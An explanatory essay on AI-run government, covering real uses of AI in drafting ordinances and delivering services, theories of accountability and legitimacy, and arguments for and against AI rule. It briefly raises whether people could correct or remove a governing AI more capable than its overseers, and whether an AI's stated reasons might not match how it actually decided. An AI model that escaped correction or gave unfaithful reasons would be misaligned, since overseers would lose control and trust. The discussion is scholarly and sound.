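# AI-run government, democratic accountability and the tyranny of the majority

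## What an AI-run government is and what democratic accountability requires

In an AI-run government, AI systems make binding public decisions rather than only advising the officials who make them. Philosophers use the broader term algocracy (rule by algorithm) for public decisions that automated systems make or heavily shape. No country is run entirely by AI. The idea matters to political theory because people in a democracy can question those who govern them and vote them out, and it is not obvious that they could do either to software or to the officials who put it in charge.

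The question is now practical because governments have begun to hand parts of their work to AI. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents, meaning software that carries out a series of actions on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". A few months earlier ProPublica had reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal safety regulations with Google's Gemini model. In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, although DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions.

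### Four degrees of handing over a decision

In the mildest form, AI advises and a person decides. Mableton, a city in Georgia with about 80,000 residents and 60 employees, uses software to check permit applications as people file them, because eight in ten used to arrive incomplete. Another tool finds past zoning decisions for officials before they vote on a new one. Mayor Owens (2026) writes in *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center* that the tools do not make decisions or replace the person accountable for each one.

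In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limits. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) interprets the ruling to mean that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. That distinction holds only while judges keep forming their own view, because a judge who followed the score every time would in practice have handed the decision to the program, even if the law still called the score advice.

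At the next degree, AI decides individual cases under rules that people wrote. For example, a legislature sets the conditions for a license, and software grants or refuses each application without an official's involvement. The Emirati plan is the closest large example. The cabinet has since approved a first group of federal services to move to AI agents, which Dubai Media Office lists as services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It is still unclear how much the agents will decide alone, since the original announcement describes AI both as a partner "to support decisions" and as able to act without human intervention.

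AI has a larger role when it writes the rules. In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, the city manager gave ChatGPT another county's draft regulations for data centers and asked for a new ordinance. The council passed the result 3–0 in March 2026 and rescinded it two months later, after it emerged that no public hearing had taken place. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which draws on reporting by the outlet Transformer, notes that the text named a zoning district the city reportedly does not have. The ordinance also gave the city manager a power that Kingsland normally leaves to its council or planning commission.

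The manager, Lee Spell, says that every ordinance gets human review, and the council did vote, so in a formal sense people decided. But the review was thin. The city's water superintendent had read another ChatGPT-drafted ordinance before it passed, yet he did not recognize its $50 inspection fee and thought its yearly $25 registration charge was a mistake. When a reporter asked Spell for the reasons behind one provision in a resolution pausing apartment construction, Spell replied that the reporter would have to ask GPT. El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT* argues that setting a fee, a distance between houses, or an official's powers is a political decision and not a matter of wording. This seems right, and it means that drafting an ordinance involves political decisions. AI-drafted ordinances are also not new. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written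 by ChatGPT* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reported that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written all of it.

In the most extreme form of AI-run government, AI has the final say. The clearest example, which has not been carried out, is a 2024 promise by a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, to let an AI bot make the city's decisions. According to a news report quoted by Reece (2024), the candidate gave a short talk at one event beside a sign reading "AI FOR MAYOR" and then sent the audience's questions to a Mac mini and an iPad. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes the failure of AI candidates and councillors as probably inevitable.

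An AI's final say can be limited in scope. The version Rost analyzes gives a highly capable AI binding authority over one defined area, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power, can override or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew its mandate periodically. This arrangement is very different from an AI mayor, but it would still be an AI-run government within its area.

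The definition therefore depends mainly on the word "binding". Humans still govern when software only advises them, but not when it settles cases or when nobody can overrule it. When software writes rules, humans still govern if the people who approve the text could explain it and would be willing to change it.

### A governing AI and automated referendums

Besides replacing officials, AI could help make decisions that formally belong to citizens. An automated referendum is a direct vote on a policy in which AI does much of the drafting, campaigning, voting or counting, so that votes can be frequent and cheap. Some designs go as far as using AI proxies, software that predicts a citizen's political choices and uses those predictions to vote for or advise that citizen.

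A governing AI and an automated referendum differ in who determines what is decided. A governing AI decides for everyone and may consult citizens' wishes or ignore them. In an automated referendum, everyone votes, and an aggregation rule (the procedure that turns many preferences into one collective decision) produces the outcome. If the software works as intended, a majority gets what it voted for.

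AI can enter a vote at several points. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with a chapter that covers software that helps work out what people prefer when they have stated only some of their preferences, software that helps them delegate their votes, and software that designs the voting rule. Designing the rule blurs the distinction between helping citizens vote and governing them, because different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. An AI that chose the rule, with no one able to reject its choice, would hold some of a governing AI's power even though every citizen had voted.

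The dangers also differ, because a governing AI could hold power that nobody can check, whereas automated referendums could let a majority act without restraint.

### Disclosure, justification and sanction

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the voters. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. "Accountability" often means little more than good government, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether an arrangement provides any.

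This gives three parts:

- **Disclosure.** The actor must tell the forum what it did, how, and with what results.
- **Justification.** The actor must give reasons, and the forum must be able to question them.
- **Sanction.** The forum judges the conduct, and something can follow from a bad judgment, from public embarrassment to a fine or the loss of office.

Bovens treats the possibility of sanction as part of accountability, whereas some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes them; otherwise an official is only providing information. Bovens does not require formal penalties, because ombudsmen in many countries can get wrongs put right without being able to punish anyone.

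Publishing information does not meet this standard, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is published. For example, a government could release the full code of a system that refuses people licenses, yet require no one to answer their questions.

Central banks show how the parts of accountability can support one another. Elected governments let central banks set interest rates partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Rost matches each part of accountability to a practice: banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their heads must testify before the legislature, and politicians control appointments. A bank may be rather opaque about its reasoning and still be accountable, because legislators can question its head and choose someone else when the post becomes vacant. This last sanction is slow, since central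 bankers usually serve fixed terms. The arrangement works because the overseers, with help from staff economists, can check whether inflation is on target without relying on the bank.

Other gaps in disclosure do more harm. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, points to one in US rulemaking, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for specific rules, and readers may not be able to detect it. Someone who wanted to challenge an agency in court for using AI improperly would first need to know which rules to challenge, so the lack of disclosure also undermines the sanction.

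Democratic accountability is the duty of those who govern to disclose what they do, justify it to the public or its representatives, and face sanctions, including removal. The Emirati announcement includes sanctions of a sort, since the government will assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopt AI. But ministers will answer for this to the country's rulers rather than to voters, so this accountability is not democratic.

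Bovens describes democratic accountability in a parliamentary system as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate much of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Ministers and members of parliament therefore both give and receive accounts, while civil servants only give them and voters only receive them.

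A governing AI and an automated referendum create problems at opposite ends of this chain. An AI that takes over a civil servant's decisions needs someone above it who can question it and answer for it. Identifying who is responsible is already hard in large organizations, because so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the whole organization liable, by blaming whoever is at the top, by holding every member responsible, or by judging each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last of these the fairest, but it suits software least because a program has no career or reputation to lose.

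In a referendum the voters decide, and no higher authority can require them to account for their decision. Taking part in a decision is different from answering for it afterwards, and Bovens criticizes the European Commission for confusing the two when it offered wider consultation as a way to improve accountability. More frequent voting could give citizens far more influence over policy, but it would not make a majority explain itself to the people it had outvoted.

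### Legitimacy from process and from results

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from the ability to make good ones. A retired judge may understand the law better than a sitting judge, but only the sitting judge can send anyone to prison.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in a decision or choosing those who do. Output legitimacy comes from a government solving the problems that people need it to solve. Most governments rely on both. Rost cites Scharpf's finding that the European Union depends almost entirely on output legitimacy, which leaves its legitimacy open to challenge when people disagree about whether the results are good.

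Arguments about AI in government tend to divide along this line, often without using the terms. In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett accused colleagues of using AI to write four resolutions. "We didn't elect the AI," she said in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* Her objection is to the process, so it would stand even if the resolutions were excellent. Her colleague Marvin Arrington Jr. also addressed the process, replying that technology doesn't vote or replace an elected official's judgment or accountability. Neither defended a system that would make decisions by itself.

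The US Department of Transportation's argument for using AI appealed to results, but only weakly. According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel told staff that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". Speed is a benefit, but it does not by itself produce better results for people who fly or live near a gas pipeline. A serious claim to legitimacy based on results would need evidence that the rules themselves were better, and someone other than the AI system would have to be able to check it.

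### Why majority rule comes with limits

Majority rule gives every vote the same weight and settles disputes that would otherwise drag on. Democracies combine it with other institutions because a majority can use its power to make itself permanent. Regular elections give the losers another chance. Rights to speak, organize and vote keep that chance real, and independent courts can enforce those rights when the people in power don't want to. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, argued that such limits are part of democracy itself, because a majority that takes away a minority's political rights has abandoned the process that gave it authority.

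The parts of this combination can conflict. Bovens notes that a court striking down a law looks like good accountability to people worried about abuse of power, but like a defect to people who think elected representatives should decide. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this the counter-majoritarian difficulty.

These limits are meant to prevent the tyranny of the majority, the use of majority rule to override the rights or basic interests of a minority. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that voters can defeat a selfish minority, but that a selfish majority can act through the constitution itself. John Adams used the phrase "tyranny of the majority" in 1788, and Alexis de Tocqueville made it famous in *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville asked why anyone who would refuse unlimited power to one person should grant it to many, and to whom a person wronged by the majority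 could appeal when the legislature, executive and jury all came from that majority. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) extended the phrase to the pressure of public opinion, which can enforce conformity without any law.

### The positions and the disputed points

Supporters of AI-run government argue mainly that a capable system might decide faster, more consistently and with less corruption than people do. Their strongest opponents hold that an AI could never have the right to rule, however good its results. Others would keep authority with citizens but let them vote through AI proxies on far more questions than they have time to study, which revives the old fear of a tyranny of the majority. A more cautious group would use AI to help people deliberate, and would change voting rules to give minorities more weight.

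Much of the disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The first is whether direct votes harm minorities more than legislatures do, and countries and US states with long histories of referendums provide some evidence on this. The second is whether anyone can hold officials to account for decisions that software made, or whether dividing responsibility among the agency, the supplier and the program leaves no one accountable. The third is whether people could still correct or remove a single governing AI once it had become much more capable than its overseers.

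## The case for letting AI govern

Most people who would let AI govern start from instrumentalism, the view that a political system's right to rule depends on what it produces, such as justice and security, and that voting matters only for its effects. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended this view of democracy, arguing that if another system would reliably protect people's rights better in the long run, that system would be the legitimate one. Instrumentalists are usually democrats, because they think elections have produced better government than kings, generals or committees of experts. An AI that reliably governed better than elected governments would take away that reason for supporting democracy.

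### The argument from results

Suppose an AI system set a country's health budget for twenty years, and fewer people died than under any budget its ministers would have drawn up. If the ministers then took the decision back, more people would die. Some of them would be children or foreign residents, who had never been able to vote, so it would not be enough to reply that the public had freely chosen worse government. Anyone who wants ministers to decide again has to say what justifies the additional deaths.

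This argument requires only that the AI be reliably better than the people who would otherwise decide, not that it be perfect. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Sætra (2020) notes that officials pursue their own interests even when their job is to serve the public, and that they can take in only so much information. Sætra uses the label "technocrats are people, too" for an old objection to rule by human experts, that they come from privileged groups and share those groups' biases. A program has no class, family or career to protect, but it can still pick up biases from its data and its makers. The argument therefore depends partly on whether those biases are worse than those of the officials it would replace.

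The weakest step in the argument is from governing well to having the right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund replies that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. Supporters of AI government can use Joseph Raz's theory of authority to make that step more carefully.

### Raz's service conception of authority

Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. People already have reasons to do things such as driving safely or paying a fair share toward public services, but they often lack the knowledge or coordination to act on those reasons well. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by treating that person's directives as binding than by relying on their own judgment.

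A family evacuating before a flood cannot see which roads are filling up. If a traffic system with data on every road tells each household when to leave and which way to go, the family will do better by obeying than by guessing. On Raz's account, the instruction replaces the family's own calculation rather than becoming one more factor in it, because people who reconsidered every instruction would lose the benefit.

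This test does not require an authority to be elected or human, but it justifies authority only over particular people on particular subjects. An AI might have authority over most people about flood routes, but none over a hydrologist who knows the river better, and none over anyone about religion. Governments claim far more, since their laws apply to everyone on nearly every subject. Raz thought that states generally claim more authority than they have, and the same would be true of an AI that took over a whole state.

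In later work, Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. This rules out an official who picks people's spouses, even if the official chooses well. People must also have reliable grounds for believing that the authority passes the test. They don't have to check every directive, but they must judge which subjects the authority handles better than they would. They may also be able to spot clear mistakes, which Raz distinguished from large ones. For example, if a column of whole numbers is said to add up to a fraction, anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum.

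On Raz's account, an AI would therefore have a stronger claim to authority if it had a long public record in a field where outsiders can check the results, though such a record is hard to judge when the AI is far more capable than the people assessing it. The account is less helpful where citizens disagree about aims. Raz believed that people have reasons whether or not they recognize them, so in principle an AI could know better than a voter what that voter has reason to want from abortion law. But the voter would have no reliable way to confirm this, which on Raz's account undermines the AI's claim to authority.

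### Sætra's defense of an AI technocracy

A technocracy is a government in which scientific and technical experts hold power. Sætra defends giving that role to AI while people continue to choose society's basic aims. The argument has three premises:

- Politics should first settle a society's fundamental moral values, and people should judge policies by those values.
- The society should adopt the policies that serve its values best.
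- AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

Sætra did not think that the AI of 2020 could run a full technocracy, and asked readers to assume the last premise. The "AI Economist", a system that designed taxes in a simulated economy, was an early sign that this premise might come true. Its taxes raised productivity and reduced inequality in the simulation.

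Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" to keep the political questions apart from the technical ones. A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. It clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra considers five reasons the society might refuse to use it.

One objection to AI rule is that people need to take part in politics. Aristotle thought that human beings fulfill their nature this way, so people governed by AI might be comfortable but stunted. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, that few citizens are politically active now, and that many might prefer more wealth and leisure. This reply succeeds, because if everyone needed full participation, representative democracy wouldn't meet that need either.

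Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. Sætra answers that they would take part, on equal terms, in debates about values, and that politics confined to basic values would be easier to follow. Some theories also base legitimacy on something other than participation, as Hobbes did with security. The reply works only if people can separate values from policies, and often they can't. Citizens might all value cheap energy and unspoiled countryside, yet disagree about how much of one to give up for the other in a particular valley. An AI could not find the best policy without an answer, and Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimize for. Citizens would be making policy again if they settled every such trade-off, but if they left the trade-offs to the AI, it would be deciding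 about values, which Sætra wants to reserve for people.

Some critics say that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because machines cannot be moral. Sætra replies that this rule would forbid self-driving cars, fraud detection software and even brake assistance, and that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of corruption. This reply defeats a blanket ban but not a narrower objection to machines issuing commands, because the people a tax law covers must obey it, while nobody has a duty to obey a car's brakes. Sætra ultimately treats the issue as one of accountability.

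Another objection is that people also cannot understand how an AI reaches its decisions. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that people could judge an AI by whether its policies brought them closer to their goals. Judging an AI this way is convincing where results come quickly and are easy to measure. A city could soon tell whether AI-set speed limits had reduced both crashes and delays. It is much less convincing for pensions, where a mistake might take decades to show.

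The philosopher John Danaher objects that opacity in existing governments is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Sætra answers that an AI technocracy would be worth having if it improved efficiency and left everything else unchanged. That standard is reasonable, but Sætra also concedes that people may fear errors they could neither uncover nor correct, and that this differs from the familiar risk of fallible leaders. The further claim that a system with no secrets is transparent by definition fails, because disclosure alone does not provide accountability.

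The last objection is that nobody would clearly be responsible. Sætra admits that ministers could not answer for an AI as they now answer for civil servants, because they would not control it in the same way. He suggests either holding the AI's producers legally responsible or creating a human council to set the AI's goals and supervise it. This is the least developed of his replies. Voters could not remove a company from office, even though a court could fine it, and a council unable to follow the AI's reasoning would struggle to know when to intervene.

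Sætra's defense depends on safeguards. People must monitor the system for bias and unintended effects, be able to intervene, and have a backup in case it fails or the public wants to use it less. Sætra cites the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many machine learning models ran into trouble because they had been trained on normal behavior and behavior had changed. Supervision matters even more because putting an AI in power also gives power to the companies that build it, most of which seek profit.

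The remaining safeguard is participation. Citizens could choose basic values through a reduced version of representative democracy, or help design the algorithms themselves. Sætra's example is WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. But the project was far smaller in scope than a national budget. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* also describes participation in technocracies as shallow and one-way, with experts treating the public's demands as a sign that they have explained policy badly.

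With these conditions attached, Sætra's proposal looks more like an unusually powerful civil service under democratic direction than rule by AI, which makes it more plausible. Sætra calls the defense "shallow" partly because it sets aside bias, discrimination and liberty, which a full case would have to address. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said government always mixes technocracy with democracy and advised against trying to "go all out".

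### Delegation that democracies already practice

A more practical argument is that democracies already delegate power to officials whom voters do not choose. Legislatures let agencies write binding rules on drugs, aircraft and pollution, and elected governments let central banks set interest rates. Most voters could not follow the reasoning behind these decisions. If such delegation is compatible with democracy, opponents need to explain why delegation to an AI under similar controls would not be.

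*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) works out what those controls might be. The paper concerns the rules that govern AI itself, such as when a company must test a new system for dangerous abilities, but much of the reasoning would apply to other technical fields. Caputo turns to US administrative law, which governs agencies, because agencies pose the same two problems as AI. They know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they may drift from the purpose Congress gave them.

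When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has to be very explicit if the question is of major importance. Caputo infers that people should delegate to AI only for specific, limited purposes, and should perhaps put some decisions off limits. For example, humans might have to make decisions about critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI themselves, or at least direct and oversee them closely.

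Procedure can partly make up for the overseers' lack of knowledge. A judge may not know whether a pollution limit is scientifically right, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification invented afterward. Agencies must also publish most proposed rules and consider comments from the public, who may know things the agency does not. Caputo would require an AI to give reasons, follow an established process, and take account of what people tell it.

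An AI might research and propose a threshold for safety testing, while an accountable person keeps the power to accept or reject it. An AI might have more freedom to decide where a company should look for weaknesses in its own systems, with a human approving only very large changes.

These conditions are sensible, but the demand for true reasons is harder to apply to AI than to an agency. Courts can compare an agency's explanation with its records, and its officials can testify. An AI's written explanation might be fluent and still not match the process that produced the decision. Caputo hopes that research on reading a model's internal workings, along with monitoring of its written reasoning, could eventually give a better guarantee of true reasons than human officials can. A legislature could delay delegation until such methods worked.

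Human approval can also become a formality. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) mentions a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to increase employment. The clerks responsible for reviewing its recommendations questioned fewer than one in a hundred.

The argument from delegation supports only certain kinds of AI-run government. An agency gets its authority from a legislature, which can take it back. Americans still argue over how much authority to delegate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them. In Caputo's account, that deference had left agencies too much freedom. An AI could hold office on similar terms, within a limited field, but nothing in administrative law shows that it could replace the legislature.

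### Whether people want AI to decide

Surveys can test the prediction that people would reject a government they took no part in, but the results vary widely with the question asked. The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain. In 2019, its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that a quarter of respondents in eight countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, its *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to AI.

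The headlines overstate what the 51% figure shows. According to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. The question combined two proposals, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could have said yes. Support also varied by country. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% were opposed in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

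IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) included a question that resembles Sætra's magical box, though it did not repeat the one about parliament. Asked to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, 90.3% of 3,010 adults in ten European countries chose the human. A boss is not a government, and people may value company at work, but the result suggests that making no mistakes is not enough for most people to prefer an AI boss.

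Worldwide surveys find more trust in AI, but mostly relative to politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds of its Global Dialogues surveys. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% agree AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers rounds of about 1,000 people each, describes the global public as consistently believing that AI could make better decisions, but 37% is a minority. People can also trust a chatbot more than a politician while trusting neither very much.

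Support for AI seems partly to reflect dissatisfaction with whoever is in power. Gur and colleagues surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People on the left and in the center supported using AI in government decisions more than people on the right did. The researchers had expected this, partly because people on the left tend to be more open to new things and partly because they might welcome any limit on that government. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but Gur and colleagues also cite research showing that people in more corrupt countries are more willing to let AI make decisions, which fits the second explanation.

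People are more comfortable with AI as a tool. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found that more than four in ten believed AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer were confident that governments would provide safeguards such as fairness, privacy protection and human oversight.

Experiments are more informative than surveys here because researchers can describe the same decision to everyone and vary only who makes it. In 2019, two German researchers ran such an experiment on the EU's annual budget, with 572 volunteers from an online panel. Some read that EU politicians decided the budget alone, some that AI decided it alone, and some that politicians approved AI's suggestions. Volunteers gave politicians alone an average of 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens take part, and AI alone about half a point less. They also rated AI alone as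 less fair and less likely to achieve the EU's goals. When politicians had the final say over AI's suggestions, the process scored lower than politicians alone on participation but about the same on everything else.

The same researchers and a colleague later tested a more concrete decision, where to build wind turbines. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI did, using data that included local acceptance of wind power. A regional authority had to approve the proposals in both. Respondents rated citizens' chances to take part about 0.23 points out of 5 lower in the AI version. There was no detectable difference in perceived fairness, expected results or approval of the decision. Telling people that energy was a matter of national security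 made no detectable difference either.

The comparison probably made AI look worse on participation than it would against ordinary practice, since German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils. The comparison also did not include an AI that decided alone. Lünich and colleagues contrast their results with a German survey in which only about 15% favored using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people judge a specific use more pragmatically than the general idea.

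Together, the experiments suggest that many people would accept AI proposals if humans made the final decision, but would object to AI making it. They do not show how people would react to an AI with a long record of success, because participants read only a description of a process and saw no results. An instrumentalist could fairly answer that attitudes might change once people saw the benefits.

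### Why willingness is not authorization

Even if attitudes did change, a favorable survey would not give an AI the right to govern. Authorizing someone means giving them specific powers through a procedure that settles what those powers are, how long they last, and how others can revoke them. People who told IE University that they would give parliamentary seats to an AI had not chosen a system, decided who would maintain it, or agreed on how to switch it off. Many people who like the idea of an AI government might object to the firm that supplied it, since CIP found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

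An election can bind the losing side because its members had an equal vote and can try to win the next one. A survey offers neither an equal vote nor a next election, so the 69% of Britons who opposed giving parliamentary seats to AI would have good reason to complain if a European average decided the matter for them.

AI can also influence how willing people are to be governed by it. In CIP's surveys, 44.5% of people said that talking to AI had left them more certain of their beliefs, and only 4.8% said it had left them less certain. An AI that governed people and also advised them every day might win their approval without governing any better.

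Public attitudes still matter, since a government that most people reject can rule only by force or habit. A legislature or a referendum could still authorize an AI to govern under a limited, renewable mandate of the kind Rost analyzes, and people who disliked the result could campaign to end it. A vote to hand over power permanently would be harder to defend, because it would deny later voters the choice that current voters had just made.

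## The case that government by AI cannot be legitimate

In reply to the argument from results, David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this gives those people any right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

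### Being right and being in charge

A surgeon knows far more about surgery than the patient does, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from training. Governments cannot rely on consent in the same way, because most people have never agreed to their government's authority. This makes it tempting to base that authority on expertise instead.

In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more power over policy, Estlund tested the idea that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. If knowing best were enough, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true. If they were powerful enough, they would also decide whether it was true. Few people would accept that, and the argument is no better if economists or an AI take the place of Catholics.

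The argument needs a principle that connects knowledge to authority. Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The belief that one's own race should rule the others, for example, doesn't qualify, so an objection based on it cannot block a justification. But a view can qualify and still be mistaken. Atheists could reasonably reject rule by the pope even if he knew God's will.

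The hardest case for this principle is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund calls rule by those who know most "epistocracy". He concedes that a well-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely, but it doesn't follow that a population's educated members would govern the rest more wisely. They might also be more prejudiced, for example, which could cancel out the benefit of their education. Researchers can correct for known biases, such as those of race or class, but a reasonable citizen may suspect that there are others nobody has found.

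A citizen could reasonably worry that an AI system had passed every test and still had a flaw from its training that nobody had thought to test for. The worry is less reasonable where anyone can compare a long series of predictions with what happened, as with floods, but it remains reasonable on moral questions, where there is no agreed result to compare with. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue suggests that the common objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, may not apply to AI. He objects instead that people ruled this way lose the chance to achieve something moral together. On this view, a country that ended child poverty because its citizens had debated it and decided to would have achieved something that a country following an AI's instructions had not.

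Caplan answered that majorities boss people too. Estlund agrees, but in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he says that some bosses have a good answer to his question. A democracy's answer cannot be fairness alone, since a coin flip would also treat everyone equally, by giving no one any influence over the result. Estlund compares elections with jury trials. A proper verdict obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner even if the jury was wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty. Democratic laws bind people for a similar reason. Elections do better than chance, and no other procedure that all qualified views could accept does better. Even if an AI were more accurate than an election, its rule would not be legitimate on this account unless all qualified views could accept it.

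Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), argues that Estlund's objection does not defeat every form of rule by the knowledgeable. Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that people subject to a government's power have a right to competence in those who use it. Brennan admits that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but considers it less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide. Applied to AI, Brennan's argument would count against ministers who ignored a much better system. But a ruler's incompetence does not establish which competent ruler should take over. Rost requires any proposal to put an AI in office to address this gap by explaining why superior ability would give the AI authority and not merely make it a useful adviser.

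### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Estlund was writing about human experts, who can usually explain their reasons. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends the worry to software that people may be unable to understand. He is concerned with ordinary systems that sort information for officials, not with machines seizing power. By sorting the information, these systems limit what anyone else in the process can do. One of his examples is a program that picks out taxpayers to audit. Officials might order every audit themselves, only have the power to stop one, or play no part.

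Danaher models his argument on what Estlund calls the threat of epistocracy. Suppose that good outcomes make public decisions more legitimate, and that some people are better than others at finding those outcomes. It then seems to follow that government becomes more legitimate as those people get more power. Estlund thinks something has gone wrong, because a government must also be able to justify its procedures in terms that citizens can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place. Governments would favor them for the same reason, their better results, and could run into the same difficulty:

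1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can take part in its decisions or understand them.
3. Therefore, relying on algorithmic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The requirement in the first premise reflects Danaher's view that both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate however bad its decisions were. Citizens need to understand more than a system's general purpose, though not every line of code. Taxpayers who know only that a program looks for likely tax evaders cannot criticize the factors it uses to find them.

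Danaher expects understanding to decline for three reasons. Companies and agencies keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even the programmers often cannot state, and each new program runs on top of others, so someone who understands one part may still not understand the whole. He gives Amazon's warehouses as an example of where this could lead. To save space, software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know why the company does this, but they need the software to find anything.

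Danaher argues that the people who program such a system may not understand it either, so they may not be its real rulers. If they did understand it, citizens would be living under a small group of experts, which is what Estlund objected to.

### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere and often hard to notice, but his main objection is moral. He thinks that anyone who wants to dismantle these systems has to count what people would lose. Software can find tax evasion that short-staffed agencies would miss, and the money pays for public services. Automation might also make some procedures fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that it can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, and has suggested that members of a privileged majority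 may dislike automated profiling because they expect human officials to go easier on them. Danaher does not fully accept this, since programmers can build prejudice into software.

The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to go on taking part. The most familiar method is human review. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher argues that reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and that any who can will probably be specialists whom judges and citizens have to take on trust.

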